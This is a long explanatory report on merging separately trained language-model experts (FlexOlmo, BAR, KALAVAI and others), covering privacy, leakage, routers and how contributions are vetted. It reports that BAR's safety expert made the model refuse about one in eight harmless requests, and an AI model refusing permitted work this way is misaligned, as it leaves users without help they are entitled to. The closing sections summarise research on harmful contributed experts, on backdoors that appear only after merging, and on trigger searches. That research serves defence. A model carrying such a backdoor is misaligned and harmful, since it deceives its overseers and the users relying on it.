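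The invented example above shows why scale matters. If the medical owner's training had produced a row twice as long but pointing in the same direction, the medical expert's score for the contract token would be 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3. That is higher than the legal expert's 1.5, even though the text is no more medical than before.

Singha and colleagues add a second training stage to fix this. Each owner freezes its finished expert and trains a small linear layer on top of it, using its own data and, if available, some public data. This training pushes the difference between the expert's output and the anchor's towards the same bell-shaped distribution for every owner, and also readjusts the router. No owner sees another's data, but every owner has to run the extra stage in the same way.

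The look-alike documents are another possible weakness. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026) argue in *MetaMoE* that choosing public documents only for their similarity to private ones yields many near-duplicates, which cover just a small part of the owner's domain. They also object that FlexOlmo's experts never train on the look-alikes, although its router later does. Their method selects public documents that resemble the private data but differ from one another, and adds them to the expert's training data.

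They compared the methods on two small problems, starting from existing models and training few weights. In the first, three image classifiers specialised in pets, flowers and satellite photographs. With the smaller of two seed models, FlexOlmo reached 92.9% accuracy, ahead of output mixing (90.3%) and far ahead of averaging the weights (74.2%). *MetaMoE* reached 94.5%. In the second, Llama-3.1-8B models specialised in three sets of common-sense questions, and the order changed:

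| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| FlexOlmo | 77.5% |
| FlexOlmo with more varied look-alikes | 79.8% |
| Outputs mixed | 79.8% |
| Weights averaged | 80.5% |
| Joint training on the private data | 81.3% |
| *MetaMoE* | 81.6% |

A likely explanation is how much the domains differed. An expert trained on one set of common-sense questions also did better than the seed on the other two sets, so the experts had learned similar things and averaging them did little harm. The image experts, however, did worse than the seed outside their own domain. FlexOlmo's complicated method therefore seems worthwhile when the owners' data differ strongly, as in its original tests, but may be unnecessary when the data are similar.

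These experiments were much smaller than FlexOlmo's own. Jiang and colleagues used 500 look-alikes per owner and sent each token to one expert, whereas the full FlexOlmo sends each to four. The results show that FlexOlmo isn't always the best way to merge experts, but because of these differences they don't overturn its main result.

### Taking an expert out again

An owner can leave FlexOlmo without anyone retraining the model. The maintainers delete the owner's feedforward blocks and the matching rows of the router, and the remaining blocks work as before. Because the owner's data changed no other weights, Shi and colleagues can guarantee that deletion removes the data's influence completely, which was not always possible with Branch-Train-Merge.

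The same mechanism lets a provider run different versions of the model for different users. If a licence allows research but not commercial use, the provider could switch the expert on for universities and off for companies. Shi and colleagues also mention toxic text, which helps a model detect abuse but might be unwelcome in a product for the general public.

They tested this by removing the news expert. The model became worse at continuing news articles, and its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. Removing one expert out of eight is a mild test, though, and the seed could already continue news articles quite well. The loss would be larger for mathematics, where the public model scored 8.2 and the merged model 48.5.

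The guarantee covers only the merged model as its maintainers run it. Singha and colleagues note that excluding an expert in their similar system disables its influence when the model is used. An owner who has published an expert's weights still can't stop people from using copies they have already downloaded. The separation also fails if someone trains the whole merged model further while the expert is active, because the other weights then adapt to the expert's outputs.

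### Can outsiders recover the data from the weights?

Keeping documents on the owner's computers doesn't keep their contents secret if the expert has memorised them. Shi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 documents from the mathematics data. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document and had it write the next 256 tokens ten times. They counted a document as extracted if any of the ten attempts was at least 90% similar to the original, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other.

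| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which never saw the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| Plain mathematics expert | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |

The public model's 0.1% is the background rate, because some texts are so predictable that a model can complete them without having seen them. To check that the attack worked, the team also ran it on a model deliberately trained 100 times on its data, and the attack extracted 60% of the documents.

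A rate of 0.7% means about 70 documents out of 10,000. That is probably acceptable for mathematical web pages, but 70 patient files would be a serious breach. The test counts only long, nearly exact copies, so it would miss a name and diagnosis in an otherwise different continuation. Anyone who holds the weights could also switch off the other blocks and prompt the mathematics expert alone, and the merged model's lower rate doesn't measure how much that would reveal.

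Shi and colleagues expected their figures to be an upper bound for the seven datasets, because the mathematics dataset was the smallest and its expert went through it three times. But their statistics list 20.3 billion tokens of mathematics and only 9.9 billion from Reddit. At 50 billion training tokens per expert, the Reddit expert would have gone through its data about five times. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so the Reddit expert may well have leaked more.

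The router row is a smaller source of leakage. Jiang and colleagues point out that FlexOlmo builds it from the average embedding of the owner's private documents, so sharing the row exposes this average. This slightly overstates the exposure, because the owner trains the row further before sharing it. Even the exact average of 1,000 documents would mostly reveal their general subject.

For private or sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend that owners train their experts with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result. The usual definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

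P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn from the trained model about whether a given record was in the data. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, including a record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%. Training procedures usually provide this guarantee by capping each record's effect on an update and adding random noise.

Each owner can decide separately whether to use differential privacy, because the rest of the method stays the same. The added noise usually makes a model less accurate, but Shi and colleagues report no expert trained this way, so the effect on FlexOlmo's accuracy is unknown. An owner also has to choose what counts as a record. If a hospital protects individual documents but one patient appears in fifty of them, the guarantee for that patient is much weaker.

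## Can reasoning, tool use and safety behaviour be trained separately too?

FlexOlmo's experts learned only to predict text. A model at that stage may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant, and now also teaches it to work through problems in steps and to call tools such as a search engine. If only one organisation could do this work, a community that pooled its knowledge still couldn't finish its own model.

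Developers have usually taught these skills in one pipeline, where they can interfere with one another. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) reports that changing one behaviour tends to break others. The Chinese company Xiaomi describes a "see-saw" effect in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), where improving one skill makes others worse. Morrison and colleagues argue that safety is especially vulnerable to this interference. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, which allows long training by trial and error, but safety lacks data that can be checked this way. Developers therefore teach it in an earlier stage, and later training on mathematics and code can weaken it.

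In April 2026 the team published Branch-Adapt-Route, or BAR, which gives each skill its own training pipeline. Some of the same researchers had already tried a simpler version in *Merge to Learn*, by Morrison, Smith and colleagues. They trained skills in scientific literature, safety and coding separately, then merged the weights with those of a general model. BAR uses a router instead, and its experts receive much more training.

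### How BAR trains an expert

The team started from a 7-billion-parameter model already post-trained for chat and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. As in FlexOlmo, they trained each new feedforward block alongside a frozen anchor block, here taken from the finished chat model. The new block starts from the weights before post-training, so its training doesn't have to undo any chat behaviour.

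An expert can go through three stages. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on up to 50 billion tokens of domain text. Supervised finetuning then trains the model on example requests with good responses. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes eight attempts at each problem, and a program checks them. The training method compares each attempt's reward r with the average for the group, which Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, write as

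Aⱼ = rⱼ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G,

where G is the number of attempts. If two of eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. The correct attempts then score 0.75 and the others −0.25, and the update makes the model more likely to write text like the correct ones.

The mathematics and code experts went through all three stages, but the tool-use and safety experts had only supervised finetuning. Morrison and colleagues then placed the four new sets of blocks beside the anchor's, averaged the experts' shared layers, and trained only the router, using 5% of the finetuning data from all the domains.

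### Why can't the shared layers stay frozen?

Like FlexOlmo, BAR freezes the shared layers, but only during mid-training. During finetuning, it also trains the embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, and the output layer, which turns the model's final numbers into token probabilities. During reinforcement learning, every shared weight can change.

The embeddings have to change because post-training introduces new tokens, such as markers that open a tool call. If the embeddings stay frozen, the model can't learn what a new marker means. A tool-use expert trained that way scored 20.3 on a function-calling test, barely above the 19.6 of a model without tool-use training. With the embeddings and output layer unfrozen, it scored 46.4. Reinforcement learning in mathematics also failed when the shared layers were frozen, with the reward staying flat.

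Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mostly adds knowledge, which feedforward blocks can store, while post-training changes broader behaviour, including how the model uses attention. Their experiments show that unfreezing is necessary but don't test this explanation.

Once the shared layers can change, they differ between experts and must be averaged when the experts are merged. This averaging did little damage: the mathematics expert scored 55.8 alone and the merged model 56.2, and in the other three domains the merged model came within a point of the expert. Yet averaging whole models after mid-training produced the useless model with a score of 6.5. This is probably because the weights had moved further in mid-training, where BAR's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 1,500 times higher than in its reinforcement learning.

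Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that simple merging works for experts that have changed only slightly, though instruction following suffered. They trained five experts from each of two Qwen3 models using only reinforcement learning, then added 60% of every expert's weight changes to the original model. Over eight benchmarks, one merged model averaged 63.7, compared with 62.3 for joint reinforcement learning on all the data. The other averaged 53.7, compared with 54.6. On one instruction-following test, the smaller merged model scored 41.0 and the specialist 49.0.

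BAR's experts also need some training data in common. When the team finetuned the tool-use expert only on tool-use examples, it scored 21.9 on chat. Mixing in the general data used to finetune the original chat model raised this to 39.3, and the tool-use score rose slightly too. The other three experts' chat scores also rose when this data was mixed in.

### How good is the merged model?

Morrison and colleagues tested the models on 19 benchmarks in seven categories. The overall score is the average of the category scores, including those for knowledge and reasoning, which BAR hardly changed.

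| Model | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial chat model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Weights averaged, with mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |
| Weights averaged, without mid-training | 36.9 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 |
| New domains trained in sequence | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
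| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Full retraining | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

BAR beats retraining without mid-training, but two of BAR's experts did have mid-training, so the comparison is not like-for-like. Full retraining is the fairer comparison, and it scores 1.4 points higher than BAR on average. The whole difference comes from code, where full retraining scores 59.6 and BAR scores 49.9. Without code, both models average 49.0.

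BAR also has a size advantage over the retrained models, which are ordinary 7-billion-parameter models, because it runs all five sets of blocks for every token. With four sets active it still scored 48.2, but with two it fell to 38.8, and its mathematics score dropped to 23.4, about the same as the initial model's. Size doesn't explain BAR's lead over Branch-Train-MiX, which also had five sets of blocks. Morrison and colleagues attribute that lead to the anchor.

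BAR's clearest drawback is the fall in chat ability, from 48.9 to 38.7. Every expert had a similar loss before the merge. One possible cause is that the initial model had been trained with reinforcement learning to follow precise instructions, and none of the experts received this training again. Full retraining also lowered the chat score, to 43.2, so separate training probably caused only part of the loss.

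### Adding and replacing experts

The team also added the experts one at a time:

| Experts beside the anchor | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 38.9 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| + code | 42.3 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| + tool use | 46.5 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| + safety | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Each expert raised the score in its own domain and left the other scores almost unchanged, which Morrison and colleagues take as evidence that the experts don't interfere. But the mathematics score is an average of two tests that moved in opposite directions as experts were added. The score on school-level word problems rose from 75.8 to 80.8, while the score on a harder test called MATH fell from 40.0 to 31.6. Some of that fall may be noise, as the paper also gives a score of 36.8 for what appears to be the same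 mathematics expert, but the score fell each time an expert was added.

The safety expert raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0, and a model without it would lose that gain. The improvement came from refusing more harmful requests. For example, the score on HarmBench, which tests this, rose from 62.8 to 90.0. The model also became too cautious. Its score on harmless requests fell from 98.8 to 88.0, which means it wrongly refused about one in eight, up from about one in eighty.

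The safety scores complicate the claim that separate training protects safety. The model retrained without mid-training had a slightly lower safety average (92.8), but it still scored 98.8 on harmless requests. Even training the new domains in sequence, which should cause the most forgetting, gave a safety score of 93.1. The safety expert clearly works, but there was little forgetting for it to prevent in this experiment.

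The evidence for replacing an expert is stronger. The team replaced its first code expert with one trained on newer data and with added reinforcement learning, then retrained only the router. The merged model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than two points. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 56.2, again with little effect on other categories.

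Replacing parts this way saves a lot of work as a project adds domains. If developers add n domains one at a time and retrain on everything each time, they process 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 domains in total, counting repeats. For ten domains, that is 55, compared with ten if they train each expert once. The saving lasts only until they upgrade the anchor, which currently requires retraining every expert.

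### Large developers also train specialists

Several companies now divide post-training in a similar way. In the Interconnects podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, two researchers who worked on post-training at Ai2 trace a shift in 2026 towards training many specialists and combining them into one model. They say developers do this mainly because skills conflict when trained together and because specialists are easier to divide among teams. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each with finetuning and then reinforcement learning.

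These companies mostly don't keep the experts as parts of the final model. They use them as teachers for a single student, through a process called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and the teacher for that subject calculates how probable it would have found each token. The training signal for a token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is log 3, or about 1.1, and the student becomes more likely to write that token. If the teacher gives it 0.02 instead, the signal is about −2.3 and the student becomes less likely to write it. The final model is no larger than the student, but one organisation has to run this last stage with all the teachers and with prompts from every domain.

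*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with other methods on a 30-billion-parameter model with three specialists. On its scale, 0 is the starting model's performance and 1 matches the specialists'. Distillation reached 0.94, joint reinforcement learning 0.88 and training the domains in sequence 0.78. Averaging the specialists' weights reached 0.33, but a better way of combining them reached 0.86.

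Other developers have kept joint or sequential training. According to Interconnects, Kimi K2.5 learned from text and images in joint reinforcement learning, while GLM-5 went through separate stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general skills. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) argues that joint training limits forgetting because no domain disappears from training for long, while merged models can behave inconsistently and often need further alignment. Wu and colleagues found that weight merging, joint training and distillation had average scores within 1.4 points of one another. With differences that small, convenience and cost may matter more than quality in choosing between them.

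### Could separate organisations do this?

Most of the evidence comes from companies, whose teams can divide post-training much more easily than independent groups can. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) notes that this kind of decentralised training often happens within one research organisation. One team trained all four of BAR's experts, starting from the same model and using the same general data, and the experts' domains were clearly different.

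*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that teachers from substantially different training pipelines did not combine well, even though they were all developed within Nvidia. Its teams developed the teachers and student in parallel, many with their own finetuning data. On a test of professional work, distillation raised the student's score only from 28.9 to 35.3, although the teacher scored 49.5. After a short round of finetuning on data like the teacher's, the student reached 46.7. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger, stronger model that didn't share the student's origin. The student ended up worse at one mathematics test than before distillation, and one version of the training collapsed completely. These results concern distillation, so they may not fully apply to BAR, but they suggest that independent groups would have to coordinate their training closely.

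BAR's router is a more direct obstacle because training it requires examples from every domain in one place, as the final stage of Branch-Train-MiX does, though it uses only 5% of the finetuning data. FlexOlmo substitutes similar public data, but Morrison and colleagues don't test whether that would work for BAR. Public examples of a specialised task may also be harder to find than public text on the same subject.

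Contributors could also no longer remove all of their data's influence by deleting their blocks, as they can in FlexOlmo. Reinforcement learning on one owner's data changes the shared layers, and averaging spreads those changes through the whole model. To remove them, the maintainers would have to average the shared layers again without that owner's copy and retrain the router.

Outside groups can try to add their own expert, because Ai2's *BAR* release includes the initial model, the separate experts and the merged model, all under a licence that permits reuse and modification.

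## What must the participants still agree on?

An outside group can train an expert for BAR without contacting Ai2 during training. But it still has to start from Ai2's weights and follow Ai2's training rules, and afterwards someone has to decide whether the new expert is good enough to keep.

*KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026) tested many of the technical conditions one at a time. Its method follows the usual sequence of copying a seed, training experts and merging them. A coordinator distributes the seed and later trains a router on a small mixture of text from all the domains. The experts remain complete models that all process every token, and the router weights their outputs.

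FlexOlmo, BAR and KALAVAI settle the main questions differently:

| Decision | FlexOlmo | BAR | KALAVAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 7B model trained on public text | 7B model already post-trained for chat | Partly trained Pythia model |
| Weights a participant may change | New feedforward blocks and one router row | New blocks, plus shared layers in later stages | All layers, or all but the first few |
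| Domains | Seven, fixed in advance | Four, fixed in advance | Two to twenty, fixed in advance |
| Router | Owners supply the rows; optional tuning on public text | Coordinator trains it on examples from every domain | Coordinator trains it on examples from every domain |

In each project, one team also decided which experts to accept and ran the merged model.

### How much did merging gain?

Kumaresan used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from many points in training. At each size, Kumaresan trained one expert on Python code, one on science questions and one on fiction. Each expert trained for 2,000 steps, or 1,000 at the largest size, and the router trained for 500. The measure is loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, averaged equally over the three domains.

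| Loss (lower is better) | 410M | 1B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2.651 | 2.474 | 2.320 |
| Best single expert | 2.404 | 2.259 | 2.266 |
| Joint training, same total steps | 2.229 | 2.097 | not tested |
| Merged experts | 2.218 | 2.090 | 2.118 |
| Gain over the best expert | 7.7% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

At the smallest size, perplexity fell from 11.1 with the best single expert to 9.2 with the merged model. But the best single expert is easy to beat, because it specialises in only one of the three domains tested. The router sent nearly all the text in each domain to the matching expert, and the merged 410M model had the same loss in each domain as that expert alone, to four decimal places. The experts did not improve one another's results, and merging mainly saved the user from having to choose between them.

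Joint training almost tied with merging, and the jointly trained model needs only about a third of the compute to run. A single 1.4-billion-parameter model did better than either, with a loss of 2.143, although the three merged 410M experts have nearly as many parameters in total. The larger model had an advantage, since each of its training steps used over three times as much compute. Both alternatives require all the data in one place, so Kumaresan presents data privacy as the reason to merge.

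The lower loss also did little to improve benchmark scores. Over five tests, the merged 1B model averaged 49.6% and its seed 50.6%. At 6.9B, the merged model averaged 52.2% and its seed 51.6%. With 500 questions per test, differences this small could be noise.

These numbers come from one researcher, who corrected two evaluation errors behind an earlier figure of 14.2% for the 410M gain. The paper's list of experiments still includes gains of 2 to 3% for the 6.9B model, so the 6.5% is less certain than the other two figures.

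### The same seed, tokenizer and architecture

A coordinator can use a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one weight differs, to check that everyone starts from the same seed. To test how much a shared starting point matters, Kumaresan started the three experts from different checkpoints of the same 410M training run. When all three started from step 10,000, the merged model's loss on a mixed test set was 2.015. When they started from steps 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000, the loss was 2.036. The router also became less accurate, giving the code expert 11% of the weight on fiction instead of almost none.

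This is a small loss, and Kumaresan's own analysis script labelled the evidence for the requirement "weak". However, the mismatched checkpoints were still closely related, and KALAVAI merges the experts' outputs. Li and colleagues found that merging outputs depends less on a shared seed than averaging weights does.

Participants have less freedom to vary the tokenizer and architecture. An expert's output is a list with one number for each token in its vocabulary, so two lists can be averaged only if the same position refers to the same token in both. Feedforward blocks can share a layer only if they take inputs of the same size. Feng and colleagues collected models with different architectures, so before merging weights they trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to imitate each one. Participants then don't need to agree on an architecture beforehand, but the project merges imitations of their models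 instead of the models themselves.

Participants have more freedom in how they train. In Kumaresan's tests, doubling one expert's batch size or learning rate left the gain over the best expert almost unchanged, and halving one expert's training reduced it by only 0.4 percentage points. Groups with different hardware and budgets could therefore work together without negotiating every setting.

The choice of seed may matter more. The main KALAVAI experiments used Pythia checkpoints from 7% of the way through pretraining, whereas a real project would probably choose a fully trained model. With fully trained seeds, the gain was 7.5% at 410M, 5.2% at 6.9B and 0.4% at 1B. Kumaresan attributes the 1B result to the seed already being competent in all three domains, but this doesn't explain why the 6.9B model gained more. A group would have to test its chosen seed, and everyone would have to agree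 before replacing it, because experts trained from the old seed would not work with the new one.

### Which layers stay frozen, and for how long?

KALAVAI allows much more to change than FlexOlmo does, because it never has to combine the experts' internal layers. The participants may still freeze the first few layers to keep the experts similar. In the 410M model, which has 24 layers, the value of freezing depended on the length of training:

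| Training steps per expert | Gain over the seed, nothing frozen | Gain over the seed, four layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| 5,000 | 17.7% | 17.5% |
| 10,000 | 16.7% | 17.7% |
| 20,000 | 14.7% | 17.0% |

Without frozen layers, training an expert for longer eventually made the merged model worse. A participant with ample computing power could therefore harm the joint result by training for as long as possible, so the group needs to agree on a limit on training length or on frozen layers. The table comes from single runs, so the crossover at about 10,000 steps is only a rough guide and may differ for other models and amounts of data.

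Participants whose hardware has little memory might prefer low-rank adapters. This technique freezes the whole model and trains only pairs of small matrices added beside some of its large ones, which leaves far fewer weights to train. The rank, r, sets the size of these matrices. In Kumaresan's tests, the merged model was 0.3% better than the best expert at r = 8, but 2.7% worse at r = 16, 7.7% worse at r = 32 and 13.9% worse at r = 64.

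The adapter experts were already worse than the seed in their own domains before the merge, by an average of 1.5% at the lowest rank and 20% at the highest, so the merge was not the source of the problem. Kumaresan blames overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new text. A poorly chosen learning rate could have a similar effect. Other projects have built working low-rank experts, so the result is a warning about this particular recipe.

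### Who covers which domain?

The participants need to divide the subjects so that the experts complement one another. Kumaresan tested merged 410M-parameter models on five domains while adding experts one at a time. With only code and fiction experts, the gain over the best single expert was 1.8%. It rose to 4.4% after adding science, 11.4% after mathematics and 13.0% after Spanish text. Each new expert helped mainly because it covered a domain that no earlier expert did.

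The largest test simulated 20 contributors, with ten experts for languages and ten for subjects such as law, finance and chemistry. All were 1B models trained for 2,000 steps, and the router trained for 1,000. Over three runs, the merged model's loss was 16.7% lower on average than the best expert's. The best expert was again a weak comparison, because the Arabic expert, which had the lowest average loss, was only 0.5% better than the seed across all 20 domains.

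Some of these domains overlapped. On medical text, the router gave the medical expert 60% of the weight and the chemistry expert 38%. On chemistry text, it gave the medical expert slightly more weight than the chemistry expert. Both domains still improved by more than 13% over the seed, so the imperfect boundary did little harm. But if contributors are paid or credited according to how often the router uses their expert, they will have reason to argue about such boundaries.

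Kumaresan also offers a rule for predicting whether a group will benefit:

gain ≈ 0.82 × divergence − 2.72

Divergence is the average percentage by which the experts lower the seed's loss in their own domains, and the gain is over the best expert. The rule predicts no benefit below a divergence of about 3.3%. Kumaresan fitted it to the first six rows of this table:

| Experiment | Divergence | Predicted gain | Observed gain |
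|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, code and fiction | 3.16% | −0.1% | 1.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B, three domains | 8.73% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Pythia 1B, three domains | 15.28% | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| Pythia 410M, three domains | 15.65% | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| Medical, legal and patent text | 18.52% | 12.4% | 10.2% |
| Tamil, Yoruba, Welsh and code | 25.65% | 18.2% | 21.8% |
| Twenty contributors | 15.68% | 10.1% | 16.7% |

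The rule gets the general direction right, but six points are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 1.28. The language experiment, which has the most influence on the slope, leaves out one of its three runs because the router failed in that run. Using the average of all three runs, 16.6%, would lower the slope to about 0.63.

The twenty-contributor result is a stronger test because it played no part in the fit. Its divergence was almost the same as that of the three 410M experts, yet the gain was more than twice as large. Kumaresan points to the high-divergence language experts, but the number of experts matters too. Suppose that each of n experts lowers the loss in its own domain by a fraction d and changes nothing elsewhere, and that all domains start with the same loss. The best expert then lowers the average loss by d/n and the merged model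 lowers it by d, so

gain over the best expert = (d − d/n) / (1 − d/n).

With d = 15.7%, this gives 11% for three experts and 15% for twenty. A rule based only on divergence can't capture this difference.

Kumaresan also proposes using the rule before training, which is hard because nobody knows the divergence until the experts exist. A short trial could provide an estimate, but the relationship changes with the length of training. The rule is more useful as a reminder that participants should bring knowledge the seed lacks.

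### Can the domains emerge by themselves?

A deeper problem with fixing the domains in advance is that much text doesn't fit neatly into one. A court ruling about a faulty medical device is both legal and medical. According to Ai2's announcement of *EMO*, a mixture of experts released in May 2026, it may also be unclear which existing expert should handle a new kind of task.

The researchers behind *EMO* let the divisions form during training, using only the boundaries between documents. Tokens from one document usually concern the same subject, so they should be able to share a small group of feedforward blocks. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all T tokens and selects the d blocks with the highest averages:

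pool = the top d blocks by (p₁ + … + p_T) / T

Each token may then use only blocks from this pool. The training procedure picks d at random for each document so that the finished model can work with groups of different sizes. Mixtures of experts also need a rule that spreads the work evenly, or a few blocks would do most of it. If this rule were applied to a handful of documents at a time, it would push the tokens of one document towards many different blocks, so the team applied it over a much larger set of documents.

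The model has 14 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion for each token, because it activates eight of the 128 blocks in each layer. After training on a trillion tokens, its blocks had formed groups for subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews. In an ordinary mixture of experts trained on the same data, the groups instead corresponded to kinds of words, such as prepositions and definite articles.

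These groups can work without the rest of the model. With only the most relevant quarter of the blocks, scores fell by about one percentage point, and with an eighth they fell by about three. The ordinary model lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively. With all blocks, the new model was roughly as good as the ordinary one, though slightly behind in four of five test categories. On school mathematics problems, for example, it scored 12.0 against 13.9.

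Nobody had to negotiate the domains, but one organisation had to pretrain the whole model on pooled data. Owners of private data therefore lose the benefit of separate training that matters most to them, which is keeping their data to themselves. A group could perhaps combine the two approaches, with one developer pretraining a modular seed and others improving parts of it. In a first test, the team trained 32 of the blocks further and put them back into the full model. The full model improved but still performed worse than the 32 blocks on their own.

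### Who trains the router, and on what?

Someone also has to train the router. When Kumaresan weighted the three 410M experts equally, with no trained router, the result was 1.2% worse than the best expert. A trained router with a single layer of weights was 7.7% better than the best expert, and a more complex router did not improve on that. The router's design therefore mattered much less than having suitable data to train it on.

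Kumaresan writes that KALAVAI contributors' data never leaves their own systems, but the router trains on a mixture of text from every domain. Participants would have to share a small sample of their data or find public text that resembles it. BAR has the same requirement, but FlexOlmo doesn't.

A coordinator could instead ask an existing language model to pick the right expert for each question, which needs no router training. When Shi and colleagues tried this, the system scored 41.5 in mathematics with their own OLMo-2 as the selector and 21.5 with Meta's Llama 3.1. FlexOlmo's router scored 51.5 without the optional tuning. Feng and colleagues found that choosing one model per question also became harder as they added candidates.

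Even a trained router can fail in one domain while working well in the others. In one of the three runs of the language experiment, KALAVAI's router sent almost all Yoruba text to the Tamil expert. Perplexity on Yoruba stayed at 41.5, compared with 7.7 in the two successful runs. The Pythia tokenizer suits neither language, so the router probably received similar inputs for both. A coordinator therefore needs to test each domain separately, which requires some text from every domain.

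### How can a coordinator spot a poor expert?

Two of the 20 simulated contributors supplied experts that made the merged model worse in their own domains, dialogue and instructions. Each expert had fewer than 300 short chunks of training text, and the merged model's loss was 24% higher than the seed's on dialogue and 13% higher on instructions. The router still gave the matching expert 97% of the weight on dialogue and 89% on instructions. It may have done so because it trained on the same few texts the experts had already memorised. Comparing each expert with the seed on unseen text would have revealed the problem.

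This comparison is harder if the contributor's data is private. The coordinator can check that the frozen weights still match the seed's, look for damage to general abilities, and test the expert on public text about the same subject. A contributor such as a hospital could also test the merged model on its own records and report only the score, but the coordinator would have to trust that score.

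An expert that scores well alone may not help the group. Feng and colleagues measured a model's value to a system by removing it and recording how much performance fell. Across 16 contributed models and six ways of combining them, they found no consistent link between this value and the model's own score, with correlations below 0.18. They had chosen the 16 strongest models, and a narrow range of ability makes a link harder to detect. Still, a coordinator should test the merged model with and without each expert. This is easy in FlexOlmo because removing an expert requires no retraining.

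The same test can expose duplicates, since removing one of two identical experts changes very little. Duplicates waste space, and Feng and colleagues report that someone who submits many copies of one model can also take over a system that selects a single model for each question. Methods that combine several models resisted this better.

### Deliberately harmful experts

In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one harmful model to a group of five normal ones, all based on Qwen2.5-7B. They made the harmful models by several methods, including instructions, further training and direct changes to the model's internal signals. They then tested eight ways of combining the group on ten benchmarks.

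| How the models work together | Largest average drop |
|---|---|
| One router chooses a model | 21.7% |
| Another type of router chooses a model | 35.0% |
| Models debate their answers | 4.8% |
| Models give one another feedback | 7.1% |
| System averages their outputs | none |
| System tests each model before averaging its weights | none |

Systems that hand the whole question to one model are the most exposed, because a harmful model can then control the entire answer. Feng and colleagues found that with two harmful models among eight, accuracy fell by up to 73% in a system that asked a language model to choose which model should answer. Averaging limits the influence of any one model. Testing each model before adding it to the average also helps, because it leaves out those that lower the score.

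Neither study tested a router like FlexOlmo's, which mixes several experts for each token, so its resistance is unknown. Owners in FlexOlmo train their own router rows, so they can influence how often the system uses their experts. This gives a coordinator a reason to inspect the rows.

Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by having an outside model score each participant's answers and exclude the lowest scorers. This and a simpler defence restored about 95% of the original performance on average, but only 89% on a test of whether models refuse inappropriate requests, and about 75% in the worst case. Adding a harmful model sometimes raised a score substantially, so the results are somewhat noisy. The team didn't test these defences on systems that merge weights or outputs.

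A backdoored model is harder to catch than one that openly gives bad answers, because it behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor, and checking each contribution alone may not be enough either. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models that seemed harmless separately formed a backdoored model when merged. A coordinator therefore has to test the merged model again after each addition.

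In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied a checker in much the same position as this coordinator. The checker has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but lacks the training data, a clean model for comparison and any knowledge of the trigger. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger, but trying about 24,000 candidates one by one found it wherever the backdoor worked well.

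In the successful search, the researchers had put the true trigger on the list of candidates, an advantage a real checker wouldn't have. Some backdoors respond to a topic or writing style, so there is no fixed word to find. No method reliably found every backdoor. But many of the altered models were unusually easy to persuade to give harmful answers, which could at least alert a coordinator to look more closely.

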